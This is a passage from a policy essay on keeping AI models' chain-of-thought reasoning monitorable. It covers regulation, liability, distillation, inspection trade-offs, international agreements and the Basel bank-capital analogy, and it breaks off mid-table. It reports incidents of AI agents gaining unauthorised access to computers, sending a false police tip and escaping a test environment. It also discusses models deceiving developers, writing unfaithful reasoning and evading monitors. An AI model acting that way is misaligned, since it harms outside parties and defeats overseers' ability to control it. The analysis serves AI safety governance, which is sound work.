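Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can use the code to show that they comply with it. The AI Office can enforce the Act's rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Office could come to expect evidence of monitorability from every signatory, or the Commission could revise the code to require it. Neither step would need the consent of a country outside the EU.

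California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. But the act sets no minimum level of monitorability. This creates an awkward incentive, because a developer that cannot follow its model's reasoning is less likely to discover incidents it would have to report.

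State laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Requiring companies to store the chain of thought of powerful agents for a fixed period would fill part of this gap without making models less capable. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the act to matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

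The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026). It provides for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) informally summarises its terms as saying that the companies should press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

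The accord's audits can help monitorability only if the auditors have to examine it and have specific claims to check. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute.

Britain has chosen to persuade AI developers. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. This suits a body with expertise but no legal power over developers, though it also makes the institute dependent on their cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and that its early access to the most advanced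 models has been under threat.

### Legal accountability and government purchasing

Accountability gives a state a reason to act that has little to do with its rivals. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI developers must not make their systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them, because unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They begin with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

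When people cause harm, courts often need to know whether they acted deliberately, carelessly or by honest mistake. An AI agent's actions alone may not settle this. One agent may enter a computer system because it misread its permissions, while another may enter knowing it has no permission, and the server's records could look identical. The difference matters for deciding what the developer should have foreseen and what it must now fix. Company investigators face the same problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's inquiries into unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

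This argument supports a duty to be able to explain what an agent did, whatever the technical means. Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's activations directly, because it expects written reasoning to reveal less as models improve. A law that required adequate evidence, but not specifically a chain of thought, would allow such methods. But it would be harder to enforce, because a court would have to decide whether a new method was good enough.

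The Hugging Face incident suggests that some legal duties would impose very little burden. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running, as Davies and Bearman report. A government could require companies to switch on the monitors they already have, at least for agents that can reach outside systems. This would secure more of the benefit of being able to read present models, though it would not help keep future models readable.

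Governments can also act through purchasing. A government that refuses to buy AI below a set level of monitorability bears the resulting higher prices or slower systems itself, but also receives much of the benefit. It can write the condition into contracts with domestic and foreign suppliers, and could base it on measures such as the legibility rating or the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor. The effect on the market depends on how much suppliers want the business. A developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere could build a readable version for the government and sell a less readable one to everyone else. The condition would also miss models that a company uses only for its own research, unless the contract covered those too.

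### What happens after a bad result

A developer can disclose that its new model is less monitorable and release it anyway. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, after reporting a substantial decrease in monitorability. The company faced considerable pressure. A press report on the model's design had caused alarm two days before OpenAI published its findings, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented that, if true, it "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). US Senator Chris Van Hollen also pressed OpenAI's chief executive for answers. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

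One release is limited evidence. The criticism came too late to change Astra's design, and it might still affect later models. But the episode also shows that a company that discloses voluntarily gives critics material that a more secretive company would have withheld. If developers conclude that they will be punished for honest reporting but not for silence, they will report less. A legal duty to report that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage, at least among those under the same law.

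Disclosure protects monitorability only if a bad result has consequences. Two researchers at Google DeepMind propose some in *The case for reasoning transparency* (Shah and Dragan, 2026), an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute. They think people can watch for scheming and deception by reading a model's chain of thought, and they want developers to preserve that ability. In Davies and Bearman's summary, they call for better measurement, closer scrutiny of training methods, and commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures. Under their proposal, a developer that wanted to move away from the chain of thought would have to show that its system had not become less monitorable.

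The last demand shifts the burden of proof to the company. Under pure disclosure, a company may adopt any design, and critics must show that it is dangerous, often without seeing the evidence. Shah and Dragan's approach requires the company, which has the evidence, to make the case for a design before it proceeds. The rule would permit a latent architecture if inspection of the model's internals could replace the lost text, so it would not limit research to today's designs. But companies would have to give up a more efficient design whenever it failed the test. The argument that acting requires little sacrifice would then no longer apply, and a state that enforced the rule alone would have to weigh the safety it gained against the competitive position it lost.

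### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for developers to share that burden by agreeing that none of them will adopt unreadable designs. An explicit pact to forgo a cheaper or more capable architecture could look like competitors agreeing to hold back innovation, and customers could argue in court that it denied them a better product.

A government could reduce the risk by exempting safety agreements from competition law or, more modestly, by issuing guidance on which exchanges of information the authorities regard as harmless. Guidance would not necessarily stop private lawsuits.

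The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. It is lowest when a developer decides on its own to publish its monitorability scores, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. Agreeing on common tests is riskier, but such tests resemble the technical standards that many industries write together. A joint promise not to use a technology is the riskiest, though it would also do the most to preserve monitorability. Legislation largely avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law do not need a private agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to prefer national rules to company pacts, but it does not settle whether an international agreement is also necessary.

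### Developers in other countries

A country or bloc can set rules for foreign companies that sell in its market. The EU's code applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Rules in a large market can also influence what companies do elsewhere, because a developer may find it easier to meet one strict standard everywhere than to maintain several versions of a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may indicate which norms will shape global expectations for frontier AI.

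This influence is strongest for disclosure, where one report can satisfy several regulators at little extra cost. It is weaker for a rule that makes models slower or less capable. A developer facing a large tax in Europe could delay or withdraw its best model there if the lost sales cost less than the tax. Regulators also cannot use market access to influence a foreign company that sells only at home, or a foreign military system that is never sold.

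Cooperation between government institutes extends further than any one law. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes from ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and Kenya. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first joint guidance on evaluating AI, completed in July 2026. If its members agreed on common tests of monitorability, each could use them in its own laws and contracts without signing a treaty. However, China is not a member, so the network cannot by itself reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other's developers.

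The plans for disclosure have the same limit. Davies and Bearman argue that shared reporting would reassure a company that its competitors are also accepting the burden of keeping their models readable, but they make this argument only for American developers. National law could largely replace an agreement among those developers, but it would not reassure them about Chinese competitors.

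## The case against binding a country's own developers

A government that makes its own developers keep their models readable cannot make foreign developers do the same. Officials who oppose binding rules mostly worry about losing a technological lead. Companies, like states in arms negotiations, worry about what outsiders would learn. Even some researchers who want readable models doubt that a rule would keep them readable, and fear what might follow if it failed.

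### Losing the lead

Vice President JD Vance raised the competitive objection as a question in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), a New York Times podcast. Asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He had just described a future in which no bank account was secure, so he was not dismissing the risks. But the question was about pausing development, not about monitoring rules.

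The administration's policy has followed the same reasoning. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. An executive order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. That month David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", warned that overregulation could lose the United States its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

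In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump said that some guardrails were possible, without naming any, and that winning would help deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable but also to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, relays Johnson's and Bessent's remarks from Reuters.

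These statements are all about a pause, a slowdown or regulation in general, not monitorability. How well they apply to a monitorability rule depends on what the rule requires. Under a moratorium, a country gives up all the progress it would have made, whereas a monitorability rule imposes only the monitorability tax. A rival gains almost nothing if the rule only requires companies to turn on monitors they already have or report test scores, but the officials' objection applies almost fully if the rule bans a latent design that turns out to be far cheaper.

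Some officials have also told companies that they are free to slow down on their own. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hobble newer competitors, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said they already had a selfish reason for caution, since they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said on television that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can simply stop without being forced to, according to *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

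This advice is hard to reconcile with the fear of falling behind China. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. If they all slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much ground as if a law had slowed them. A voluntary slowdown does have one competitive advantage, because a company can abandon it the day a rival catches up, while a legislature may take months to repeal a law. That is a reason to make a law easy to suspend, but it doesn't show that a law would lose the race and a voluntary slowdown would not.

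The administration has also restrained an American developer without waiting for China. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law. Officials will apparently accept some competitive loss when a danger is specific and immediate, but they are less likely to do so for a gradual decline in monitorability.

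Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, take Vance's question as a request for assurance. If he could be confident that China would keep its side of a bargain, his stated reason for not pausing would disappear. They think this lack of confidence could become the main obstacle to restraint as the risks grow more obvious, and that technical ways of checking compliance could reduce the problem. Kratsios also thought talks with China about shared risks could be productive, but less than two weeks later The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had rejected calls for cooperation. A joint rule would slow both countries, so it is compatible with Trump's stated aim of keeping the American lead, though it would not be compatible with an aim of widening it.

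### Competitiveness in Europe and China

European governments have less of a lead to lose, and worry more about investment and American retaliation. The British research institute Chatham House says in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that pressure from industry, anxiety about growth and fear of a backlash from Washington have pushed the European Union away from safety and towards competitiveness. France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Britain's government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American investment. Chatham House expects rapid progress on global rules only after a crisis.

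The fear of a backlash has some basis. Fortune (2025) reported from the Paris AI summit that Vance had suggested rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's social media platform, X. A European monitorability rule would fall mainly on American companies, because Europe has few frontier developers of its own. The more likely consequence for Europe is therefore a trade dispute or delayed access to the best models.

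In Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI, while other Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to the technology. In the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Qi quotes Chinese experts who see both the American call to slow down and the American refusal to do so as ways of containing China. The experts are not officials, but a monitorability rule proposed by Washington could meet the same suspicion. Efficient designs are most valuable to a country short of advanced chips, so asking China to promise to forgo such designs could look like a demand that it give up its best chance of catching up.

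### What openness gives away

Anyone who can see a model's full chain of thought can use it to build a competing model, through a method called distillation. A rival sends the model many problems, saves the replies and trains its own model to produce similar text. Final answers are useful for this, but a raw chain of thought is more useful because it also includes the steps between the question and the answer, along with any mistakes the first model corrected. The rival does not have to steal any files, and an ordinary customer account may be enough.

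Developers can try to prevent this by showing customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Davies and Bearman also cite work by Anthropic on detecting such attempts. A law that made companies publish raw reasoning would most help foreign developers who are behind, since they have the most to learn from it.

But the danger comes from publishing a model's reasoning, and a company can keep that reasoning readable without showing it to customers. A monitorability rule could require developers to store the reasoning, let a few approved examiners read it and publish only the test results. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has said it may give outsiders access to raw reasoning where this is proportionate to a specific purpose.

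Details of a model's architecture are harder to share safely. Examiners who read a model's reasoning can't tell from the text alone whether the model needed to write it, so they also need to know something about its architecture. Anthropic says it would generally try to give outside evaluators such details when they are highly relevant to a risk, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are awkward to steal because they fill enormous files, but an idea for a better architecture may fit into a few sentences, which an examiner can't be made to forget after the evaluation.

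OpenAI's Astra shows how this secrecy hinders outside scrutiny. Press reports said that the model used a "looped transformer", a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The design is the first thing outsiders would want to know about when judging how far to trust Astra's text, but it is also what a competitor would most like to copy.

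### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Rival states faced a similar problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors may learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also reveal how to attack it. They reason that arms races are so expensive that two rivals should usually be able to find a limit that leaves both better off. Fear of cheating can't, in their view, fully explain why so few agree on one, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

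In their model, state A offers state B a reward for not arming. B loses the reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, which A will notice, or if A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be the largest reward A can afford, *G* what B gains by becoming armed, *k* what an attempt costs B, *q* the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period, and *m* the chance that A detects one that has not. Leaving out the small discount for delay, a deal without inspections can hold if

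(q + m(1 − q)) × S ≥ q × G − k

Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *q* is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 7 and the left-hand side is 2 + 8m, so A must detect at least 62.5% of unfinished attempts to deter B from cheating. If A's spies and satellites would detect only 30%, B has to admit inspectors, who also learn about B's defences. If inspections thorough enough to reach 62.5% would make attacking B more attractive to A than keeping the deal, no level of openness will prevent both cheating by B and an attack by A.

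Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- **Iraq after the Gulf War.** Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because he feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him. The CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
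- **The years between the world wars.** The great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Checking those factories would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want anyone to discover how low its military stocks had fallen.
- **The Cold War.** The superpowers could limit missiles in fixed silos once satellites were able to monitor them. Mobile missiles required inspections, and the two sides agreed to these only after negotiators had narrowed them to protect other military secrets.

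AI is more like the aircraft than the battleships. A bank and an army can use the same model, and a developer can switch to latent reasoning without building anything a satellite could photograph. An inspector might have to examine the model's design or weights to tell whether the developer had switched. Chatham House's analysts think China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes.

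Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to ease when the two sides trust a third party to inspect, when technology lets each watch the other from a distance, or when both societies are open. The United States and China don't fit the last condition well. Foreign governments can learn a good deal about American AI from the press, the courts and former employees, so Washington would probably need inspections more than Beijing would. During the Cold War, the United States likewise favoured inspections while the more closed Soviet Union resisted them. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman has since found that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

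The trade-off counts much more against inspections between rivals than against a domestic law. If an American regulator reads OpenAI's logs in confidence, China learns nothing unless someone leaks them or breaks into the regulator's computers. The competitive objection, by contrast, is strongest against a law that binds one country alone and weakest against a treaty that also binds its rivals. A government that accepts both objections will reject the domestic law because rivals are free to ignore it, and the treaty because checking compliance would expose secrets. It could accept the treaty only if inspectors could confirm compliance without learning much else.

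### Whether the text is worth protecting

Even an inexpensive rule that leaked no information would achieve little if a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answers. Barez and colleagues raise this objection in the title of their paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which Davies and Bearman cite on the danger of unfaithful reasoning.

Researchers can check in several ways whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They can put a hint in a question and, if it changes the answer, see whether the reasoning mentions it. They can alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relied on that part. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying hidden information.

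Results for recent models are mixed. Anthropic has consistently found some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, although its more powerful models have been improving. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations, and that Astra was substantially better at controlling what it wrote. After adjusting for text length, Google DeepMind found no such increase in control from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Written reasoning is therefore not becoming uniformly less reliable, but a law based on the assumption that it is reliable could give ministers false confidence and lead them to neglect other safeguards.

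An incomplete record can still be useful. Police consult phone records even though suspects can also meet in person. OpenAI found earlier that monitors usually do much better with the chain of thought than without it, and that finding holds even if the text doesn't explain everything the model did. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive. To do so, Davies and Bearman point out, it would have to deliberately obscure its reasoning and still complete the task.

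The objection is stronger against a rule that requires models to produce text than against one based on what a monitor can catch. Davies and Bearman would reconsider the priority of preserving the text if it became less useful to monitors. A government could write that condition into the law, so that the duty to keep reasoning in text would end once reading the text no longer helped.

### If a ban collapses

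A ban on latent reasoning could also work for some years and then fail. Delaney, who helped write the main policy proposals for preserving readable reasoning, has doubts about them for this reason. A few more years of readable models would give researchers time to study systems they partly understand and to use them in important safety work. But developers would keep acquiring computing power during the ban. If the ban then collapsed, they could apply all that power to the newly permitted designs, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in capability. Delaney leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning but calls himself undecided.

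Suppose, for illustration, that developers' computing power doubles every year, and that latent designs would double the work they get from each chip every two years. After four years, developers could do 16 × 4 = 64 times as much as at the start without a ban, and 16 times as much with one. If the ban then collapsed and the designs were ready to use, they might go from 16 to 64 within months. They would end up no further ahead than without the ban, but regulators and the people who build monitors would have much less time to adapt to a fourfold gain that would otherwise have been spread over four years. In return, the world would have had four years in which the most capable models were weaker and easier to read than they would have been without the ban.

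A ban on latent designs is especially likely to be lifted under pressure if only one country imposes it. Foreign developers would go on improving the designs, and each success would add to the pressure. Once the ban was lifted, domestic developers would rush to adopt the designs with little experience of monitoring them. A joint ban would face less of this pressure while its members kept to it, although Delaney expects latent designs to prevail anyway if they prove efficient enough.

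A less absolute rule would reduce the danger. Shah and Dragan's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. Developers would adopt new designs one at a time as researchers learned to read models' internal activity, so they would have fewer unused gains to exploit if the rule fell. Governments could also let researchers build small latent models during a ban to learn how to monitor them. That research would make an orderly end to the ban safer, but it would also give developers better designs to deploy if the ban ended suddenly.

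## The case for an international agreement

Officials mainly cite foreign rivals as the reason not to bind their own developers, and a rule that also covered those rivals would largely remove that reason. Delaney and colleagues make the fullest argument for considering such a rule on monitorability. They think the need for a treaty depends on the size of the monitorability tax, which determines whether companies can solve the problem themselves, one government has to step in, or several governments must act together.

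### Three levels of coordination

If the monitorability tax is small, developers could simply promise one another to keep their models' reasoning in readable text. Each company benefits from being able to read its own models' reasoning, so it has little reason to break the promise. As the tax grows, breaking the promise becomes more profitable, and the other companies have no real way to punish a company that does so.

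A government can require every developer in its jurisdiction to keep AI systems monitorable. When the requirement is burdensome enough to drive research abroad or leave the national industry behind, it is likely to last only if the countries with competing developers adopt it together.

Delaney and colleagues weigh the tax against the benefit to society, so no fixed size of tax separates the levels. They expect monitoring to matter more as companies and governments put AI to higher-stakes uses, which would justify coordinating even when the tax is larger. But Delaney tentatively guesses that unreadable designs would probably prevail despite any agreement if they were more than about three times as efficient. A treaty is therefore most useful when the tax is moderate, as in the middle zone of the two-state illustration.

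Nobody yet knows how large the tax will be, so Delaney and colleagues recommend three steps that would be worthwhile whatever its size. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results. Governments should develop ways to verify compliance before they adopt a rule. Outside researchers should look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail. Preparing for verification matters most for a treaty, because a government that waits until the tax is known may find its developers already dependent on unreadable models. Even without a treaty, the verification measures that Delaney and colleagues sketch could support a national law or an agreement between companies.

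Delaney thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be difficult but possible, provided that both come to see readable reasoning as essential to safety and preserving it as in their mutual interest. Rivals have cooperated out of mutual interest before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In both cases each side recognised the danger, but neither had to give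 up a cheaper or more capable technology that its rival might adopt.

### How an agreement changes incentives

A treaty can change what a state gains by complying and by cheating. In the earlier higher-cost example, a state gets 5 under a joint rule, −2 if it acts alone and 7 if it free-rides.

A treaty can remove the risk of acting alone by providing that its duties begin only once both states have ratified it. A state that ratifies then gets a payoff of 5 if the other does the same and stays at 0 if it doesn't, so ratifying cannot leave it worse off. Either state may later be tempted to quietly drop the rule and get 7. The treaty can strengthen the other state's threat to drop the rule in return by defining in advance what counts as a breach and what response is permitted.

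Under a shared standard, neither side falls behind the other by complying, but only if the rule burdens both about equally. If each state could define monitorability for itself, one might choose a definition its developers already met and gain an advantage over a partner that had taken the duty seriously. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to argue at length over definitions, with each side favouring the one its own companies could meet most easily.

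Members can also refuse to buy models from a state without the rule, or to sell it advanced chips. That state then has to weigh the loss against the gain from free-riding. In the example, the loss must be greater than 2, the difference between 7 and 5, to deter free-riding. If members would detect only half of all violations, it must be greater than 4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft agreement that would restrict exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out.

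Withholding chips could backfire by making models harder to monitor, because scarcity makes efficient latent designs more valuable. Offering chips to states that comply would have the opposite effect, because a developer with plenty of computing power can more easily keep its models readable. But the extra chips would also help a rival build more capable models, which is why the United States restricts their sale.

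Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would follow export controls with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so each member would prefer that others impose them. In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, a study of financial regulation, Simmons (2001) expects powerful states to use international institutions to coordinate punishment for this reason. Even a well-coordinated coalition would find it much easier to punish a small state than the United States or China. If one of those two broke the agreement, the most credible penalty would probably be that the other stopped complying too.

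Some states might need a reward to join. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For monitorability, sharing technical methods might do more good than money. If a leading country shared its methods for training readable models, it would reduce the recipient's monitorability tax as well as compensating the recipient. Sharing would be safe only if the methods did not also make models much more capable.

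### Who has to join

The agreement would have to cover every country whose developers could compete at the frontier, above all the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, they estimated, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They still think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the two countries could bring in or hold back everyone else.

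A monitorability agreement can survive a country's refusal to join more easily than a halt can, because its members' developers keep advancing. How long it survives depends on the monitorability tax, meaning the efficiency members give up to keep their models monitorable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a design that cut the computation by a factor of 1.7 would make up a six-month lag. The same research credits the Transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to nearly two years of progress. If a latent-reasoning design brought a similar gain, a country two years behind could almost catch up with members that had renounced it. In practice it would probably recover less, because a country that far behind tends to be short of chips as well as behind on algorithms.

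Any rule with more than a small tax would therefore need China's participation, though members might manage for some time without countries further behind. Members could also include an escape clause that let them suspend the rule if an outsider approached the frontier with unreadable models. The clause would make joining less risky, but it would allow a single holdout to bring down the agreement.

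A country that stayed out of the agreement would do more damage if it also attracted developers from member countries. Members could discourage developers from moving by applying the rule to every model sold or run on their territory.

### The Basel Accord on bank capital

In banking, a country that wanted a costly safety rule but feared giving foreign competitors an advantage obtained a common standard. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer. More capital makes a bank safer but more expensive to run. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) illustrates the cost with two banks that each hold $100 in assets, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If both banks' shareholders demand a 50% return, the safer bank must earn $2.50 and the riskier one only $1.25, so the riskier bank can charge its customers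 less.

In the early 1980s Mexico, Argentina and Brazil became unable to service their debts. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent the three countries the equivalent of 140% of the banks' capital, according to Oatley in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. The International Monetary Fund was to lend the countries the money to pay, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to contribute but demanded stricter rules for the banks in return. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from abroad, particularly from Japan, partly because foreign capital rules were weaker.

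*Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes how this resistance backfired on the banks. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, shared their concern about competition, and American regulators at first offered a mild five-point plan without a formal capital standard. The banks rejected even that, and successfully challenged the regulators' authority to set capital levels. Congress responded in 1983 with a law providing for a capital standard for all American banks. To ease fears about competition, the law also gave the Federal Reserve a mandate to seek an international agreement.

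Volcker presented his plans in March 1984 to the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries. One insider said the members greeted them "with a yawn". The United States then negotiated with Britain alone, which already had similar rules, and the two countries completed a joint standard in January 1987. They controlled access to the world's two leading financial centres, and they signalled that banks from countries with different standards might be shut out.

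They targeted Japan first. Several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the American market had to wait longer for licences, and Japan joined the talks although its finance ministry did not think its banks needed more capital. Japan wanted banks to be able to count 70% of the unrealised gains on shares they owned as capital, and settled for 45%. The three countries agreed in September 1987, and the rest of the committee followed in December after bargaining over exceptions for their own banks. The final accord of July 1988 required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and gave them until 1992 to comply. By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had implemented it, although, as Quillin points out, it had no enforcement mechanism.

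Scholars disagree about whether the accord made its members better off. Kapstein sees it as a response to a shared problem, in which national rules could no longer keep global banks safe and governments had often deregulated to give their own banks a cost advantage. He attributes the agreement to market forces, growing consensus about the risks, and leadership by powerful states. The Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability* cautions that the usual reasons for regulating banks do not necessarily justify international minimum standards.

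*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that the accord offered no joint gains. In this account, American politicians used it to solve a domestic political problem and to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial power to make the existing arrangement unavailable. Blom doubts that the Americans pushed the costs onto their competitors, citing off-the-record interviews from the 1990s. The compromise on share gains also suited Japan, because a booming stock market let its banks reach the 8% standard.

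### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these scholars was writing about AI, so applying their work to it is an extrapolation. The politics look similar at the outset. Legislators want a safety rule, the industry warns that foreign rivals will profit, and the legislature can respond by pairing a domestic rule with an instruction to seek a common international one. Basel also suggests starting with a few willing countries instead of waiting for everyone. If Oatley and Nabors are right, a reluctant country might join without sharing the leader's view of the danger, as long as refusing would hurt it enough.

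China would be harder to pressure than Japan was. Japanese banks wanted to do business in New York and London, and Japan was a close ally that relied on the United States for its defence. Chinese AI developers have a very large market at home, so Washington's main leverage would be chips, and withholding them could backfire.

Buyers may also reward monitorability less than banks rewarded sound regulation. Simmons explains that banks deal with one another constantly but cannot easily judge each other's soundness. Once the leading financial centres had adopted a clear standard, a bank from a country with weaker rules looked like a risky partner, so other countries had a commercial reason to adopt the same standard. A company buying an AI model can see its price and performance at once, but may never learn about a failure that a readable chain of thought would have revealed.

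Simmons also considers rules that countries have a commercial reason to reject and whose rejection harms the dominant state. Such rules spread only under political pressure, often applied through an institution that gathers information about compliance. Monitorability rules probably fit this description better than bank capital rules do, unless large customers start to insist on monitorability.

Supervisors could calculate a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, whereas developers still measure monitorability in different ways. Even with a clear measure, banks learned to meet the standard without becoming safer. The accord treated loans to top-rated companies and to heavily indebted start-ups as equally risky, so banks had reason to prefer the start-ups, which paid more interest. Banks could also repackage their loans so that they had to hold less capital, without reducing their risk. Oatley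 reports a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used in this way were worth more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks. A developer could similarly raise a fixed monitorability score without making its models easier to monitor.

The process was also slow. The final accord came five years after the American law, banks had four more years to comply, and governments agreed on a replacement only in 2004. Oatley argues that international negotiation is poorly suited to rules that go out of date quickly. He would prefer governments to agree on broad principles, pursue them through national regulation and submit to international review. For monitorability, this approach would let tests change as models do, but it would also give each government more room to favour its own developers, which a common standard is meant to prevent.

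### What rivals could work on together

Rival governments could cooperate on technical work before they were ready to accept a common rule. Bucknall and colleagues examine what each side would risk. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They assess these risks in four areas.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for sabotage |
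|---|---|---|---|---|
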